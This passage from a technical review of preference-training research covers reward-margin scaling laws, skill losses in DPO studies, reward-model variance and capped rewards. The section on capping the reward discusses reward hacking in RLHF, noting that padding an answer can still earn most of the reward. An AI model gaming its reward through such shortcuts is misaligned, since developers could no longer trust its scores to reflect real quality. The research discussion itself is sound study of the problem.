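To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, log M explained 99.0%, and a linear function of M explained 57%. For the two larger models, √log M fitted significantly better than log M.

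The law explains why gains run out, but not why quality then falls. In the proof, the ideal reward model gives each response its expected true score, given the data. Optimizing harder against that score never lowers quality on average, so the predicted curve flattens rather than falls. The experiments also chose or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and Aouad and colleagues leave experiments that train the model for future work. The warning still seems relevant to DPO, because a developer who trains on ten times as many pairs usually also makes ten times as many updates, and the loss does not limit the extra divergence to 2.3.

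### Three skills under one rising margin

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, November 2026) tracked the reward margin and specific skills through the same training runs, using Qwen3.5-4B and eight random seeds. Yuan fixed the analysis plan after pilot runs on two seeds and before running the other six.

The 647 preference pairs concerned company filings. In 447 of them, the preferred response was a long analysis, and the rejected one was about half as long, with its numbers and dates removed. In the other 200, the rejected response called the wrong software tool. Because length alone could have distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one in the 447 pairs, the loss averaged log-probabilities over tokens. It also included a likelihood term for the preferred responses.

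These margins are averaged over tokens, so they look much smaller than they are. With beta at 0.5, a margin of 7 means a difference of 14 per token, so a typical token of a dispreferred response had become about a million times less likely. For a 100-token response, the ordinary summed margin would be about 700.

Yuan tested three skills on 160 questions each. For extraction, the model had to pull a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date out of a passage. For JSON calls, it had to write a correctly formatted request to the right tool. For routing, it had to write the label of whichever of five categories a question belonged to. The table averages Yuan's results over the eight seeds.

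| Margin during training | Extraction (%) | JSON calls (%) | Routing (%) | Routing answers without a valid label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 97.5 | 98.8 | 93.8 | – |
| 0.75 | 98.8 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 99.5 | 93.9 | 81.6 | 0.7 |
| 3.1 | 98.8 | 89.1 | 58.7 | 19.6 |
| 5.1 | 97.9 | 93.0 | 62.6 | 13.3 |
| 6.7 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 63.6 | 10.6 |

Extraction ended 0.55 points below its starting level, and an equivalence test ruled out a change of more than 5 points. JSON calls lost 3.52 points and narrowly failed the same test because one of the two confidence intervals reached −5.3. Routing lost 30 points, and the share of correct answers fell by 23 points while the margin grew from about 1 to 3.

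At a margin of 3, the model often invented labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", in the same style as the real ones. Later it invented fewer labels but chose the wrong valid label more often, so the partial recovery came from better formatting, not better judgment. Performance on JSON calls was also lowest at a margin of 3, almost 10 points below where it started, and then regained most of the loss.

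The margin generalized almost perfectly to new pairs from the same source. It ended at 7.1 over all the training pairs and 7.0 on held-out pairs, so memorization doesn't explain why the model lost a skill that the pairs didn't cover.

More than 96% of the margin came from making dispreferred responses less likely. The preferred responses stayed about as likely as before, presumably because of the likelihood term. That term prevented most of the likelihood displacement seen in other studies, but it didn't protect routing.

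The likelihood term may have contributed to the damage. Most of the preferred responses were long analyses, and ordinary fine-tuning on these could by itself make a model worse at answering with a single label. Yuan ran no version without the likelihood term and none with that term alone, so the study can't separate the effect of the margin from that of the other training. Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because its one-label answers are least like the long analyses, but three tasks are too few to test this.

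### Two ways to misread the results

Extraction also seemed to collapse at first. When Yuan required answers to match the key exactly, average accuracy at a margin of 3 was 62%. Most of the answers marked wrong differed from the key only in form, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". Accepting both forms raised accuracy to 98.8%. Studies that report lost skills after preference training need to check for such differences, because the training changes how a model phrases its answers.

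The margin also depended on how Yuan measured it. To save memory, Yuan trained with the base model's weights compressed to 4 bits each. The average margin on the training pairs was 7.1 with the compressed weights but 2.95 when Yuan attached the same trained additions to the uncompressed model. The analysis pairs had a wider margin than the tool pairs with compression (8.1 against 4.9) but a narrower one without it (2.5 against 4.0). A margin of about 3 could therefore correspond to either the worst point for routing or the end of training, depending on whether the weights were compressed.

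The study included no harmful requests. Refusing is like routing in that the model chooses among a few options, but the similarity is too loose to predict that refusals would suffer similar damage. The runs also changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters, and training all the parameters might have different effects.

### The correlation of −0.91

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.91 between reward margin and logic skill, which seems to be strong evidence against wide margins. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO, using a fresh 200-step run for each of 13 beta values from 0.0005 to 0.1. The logic score came from three problems. It measured how much more likely the right answer was than a wrong one, per token, so the models never had to write an answer.

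The correlation of −0.91 holds only for LLaMA-2-7B; for Mistral-7B it was +0.27. Pollanen describes LLaMA's logic score as flat across the betas, and the reported scores were negative, meaning that the model favored wrong answers. Because a correlation measures how closely two numbers move together, not how far they move, the −0.91 may reflect small changes in a skill that the model lacked throughout.

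Varying beta also makes the margin hard to interpret. In DPO, a larger beta normally keeps the model closer to its reference, although Pollanen calls it stronger pressure. Selected Mistral results show the problem. The third column divides the margin by beta. If the reported margin includes beta, as it usually does, this gives the change in the likelihood gap.

| Beta | Final margin | Implied change in likelihood gap | Logic score |
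|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 2,800 | −0.40 |
| 0.008 | 7.3 | 913 | +0.16 |
| 0.009 | 5.0 | 556 | −0.06 |
| 0.012 | 4.5 | 375 | +0.15 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 83 | −0.38 |

The run with the widest margin changed the likelihood gap least, so in these runs a wider margin didn't mean that training had separated the responses further. The table supports Pollanen's advice not to choose beta by the margin, since the widest margin came with one of the lower logic scores. But narrower margins weren't reliably better, since the highest logic score came with the second-widest margin of the 13 runs.

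In another test, Pollanen compared 200 steps at a beta of 0.01 with 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 with the first schedule and −0.12 with the second. Pollanen concludes that early training at a high beta does lasting damage. But the second schedule also had twice as many steps, and without a run of 400 steps at 0.01, the extra training can't be ruled out as the cause.

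*Capability Traps in DPO*, a summary from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes the same pattern in three open models and also advises testing skills directly. It appears to cover the same experiments, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

### When gaps are too small to teach

Small differences in reward have a cost of their own. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. They proved that training must be slow if that model gives similar scores to the responses the language model is likely to write. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows in proportion to

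(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose a language model writes two responses equally often, and the reward model scores them +0.5 and −0.5. If the scores shrink to +0.005 and −0.005, the ranking stays perfect, but the variance falls by a factor of 10,000 and the minimum time rises about 21-fold.

The researchers tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that larger numbers alone wouldn't increase a model's variance. One reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were close together, with a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models with more widely spread scores, including one that ranked only 66% of the language model's own responses correctly but had a variance of 0.63. During the first couple of epochs,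 training on one of the imperfect models even worked better than training directly on the true reward.

That advantage can disappear with longer training on an imperfect reward, where true quality leveled off sooner and could fall. In a further experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest rise in the trained score, but true quality didn't rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate. After one epoch of the Pythia runs, variance alone correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, and a combination of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94, though this comparison included only a handful of reward models.

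These results favor wide gaps in a separate reward model's scores, at least early in training. They don't transfer directly to DPO, where every pair starts with the same weight. The closest DPO result is the steep drop in win rates that Xiao, Ye and colleagues found when the data gap was very small.

### Capping the reward

A reward that rises steeply at first and then levels off could allow fast learning without an endless incentive to raise the score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes this for reinforcement learning. Its method, Preference As Reward, compares the new response with another response to the same prompt and uses the predicted chance of winning as the reward:

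capped reward = σ(score of the new response − score of the comparison response)

In practice the method averages this over several comparison responses. Raising the lead from 0 to 2 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 6 to 10 adds only about 0.002, so extreme scores earn little extra reward.

The cap also limits how far RLHF's ideal model moves from its reference. With beta at 0.1, capped rewards can change the relative odds of two responses by at most a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. An uncapped reward difference of 6 would change them by a factor of e^60. IPO's target margin is finite for the same reason.

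But the cap applies to real quality and shortcuts alike. If padding an answer raises its score by 2, the model still gets most of the available reward for padding. The cap also shrinks the differences between responses that already score well, which, by the variance argument, slows further learning, including useful learning. Because the cap reduces over-optimization but slows learning, the right level depends on how far the reward model's high scores can be trusted.

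### Can the margin tell a developer when to stop?

Yuan's runs had no single margin at which the model did best on every task, which a stopping rule based on the margin would need. Of the points tested, extraction was best at a margin of about 1, while routing and JSON calls were best before preference training began. Once training had started, JSON calls did better at the final margin than at any earlier one. Stopping at a margin of about 1 would have avoided most of the damage to routing, but routing would still have dropped by 12 points.

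Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between DPO's win rates and two other training metrics, its loss and the share of preference pairs its implicit reward ranked correctly. With IPO, ranking accuracy was weakly related to win rates, but only because larger models did better on both.

The margin is still useful for deciding when to test, as long as the model, data, loss, beta and numerical precision stay the same. A margin that stays near zero suggests that the model isn't learning the pairs, and a fast-growing one is a reason to test more often. The margin of Yuan's model rose from 1 to 3 in about 60 steps, and a developer who tested only at the end would have missed the worst of the damage to JSON calls. Developers should decide when to stop based on the answers the model writes at each checkpoint. For safety training, the test prompts need to include unfamiliar harmful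 requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks that the preference pairs don't cover.
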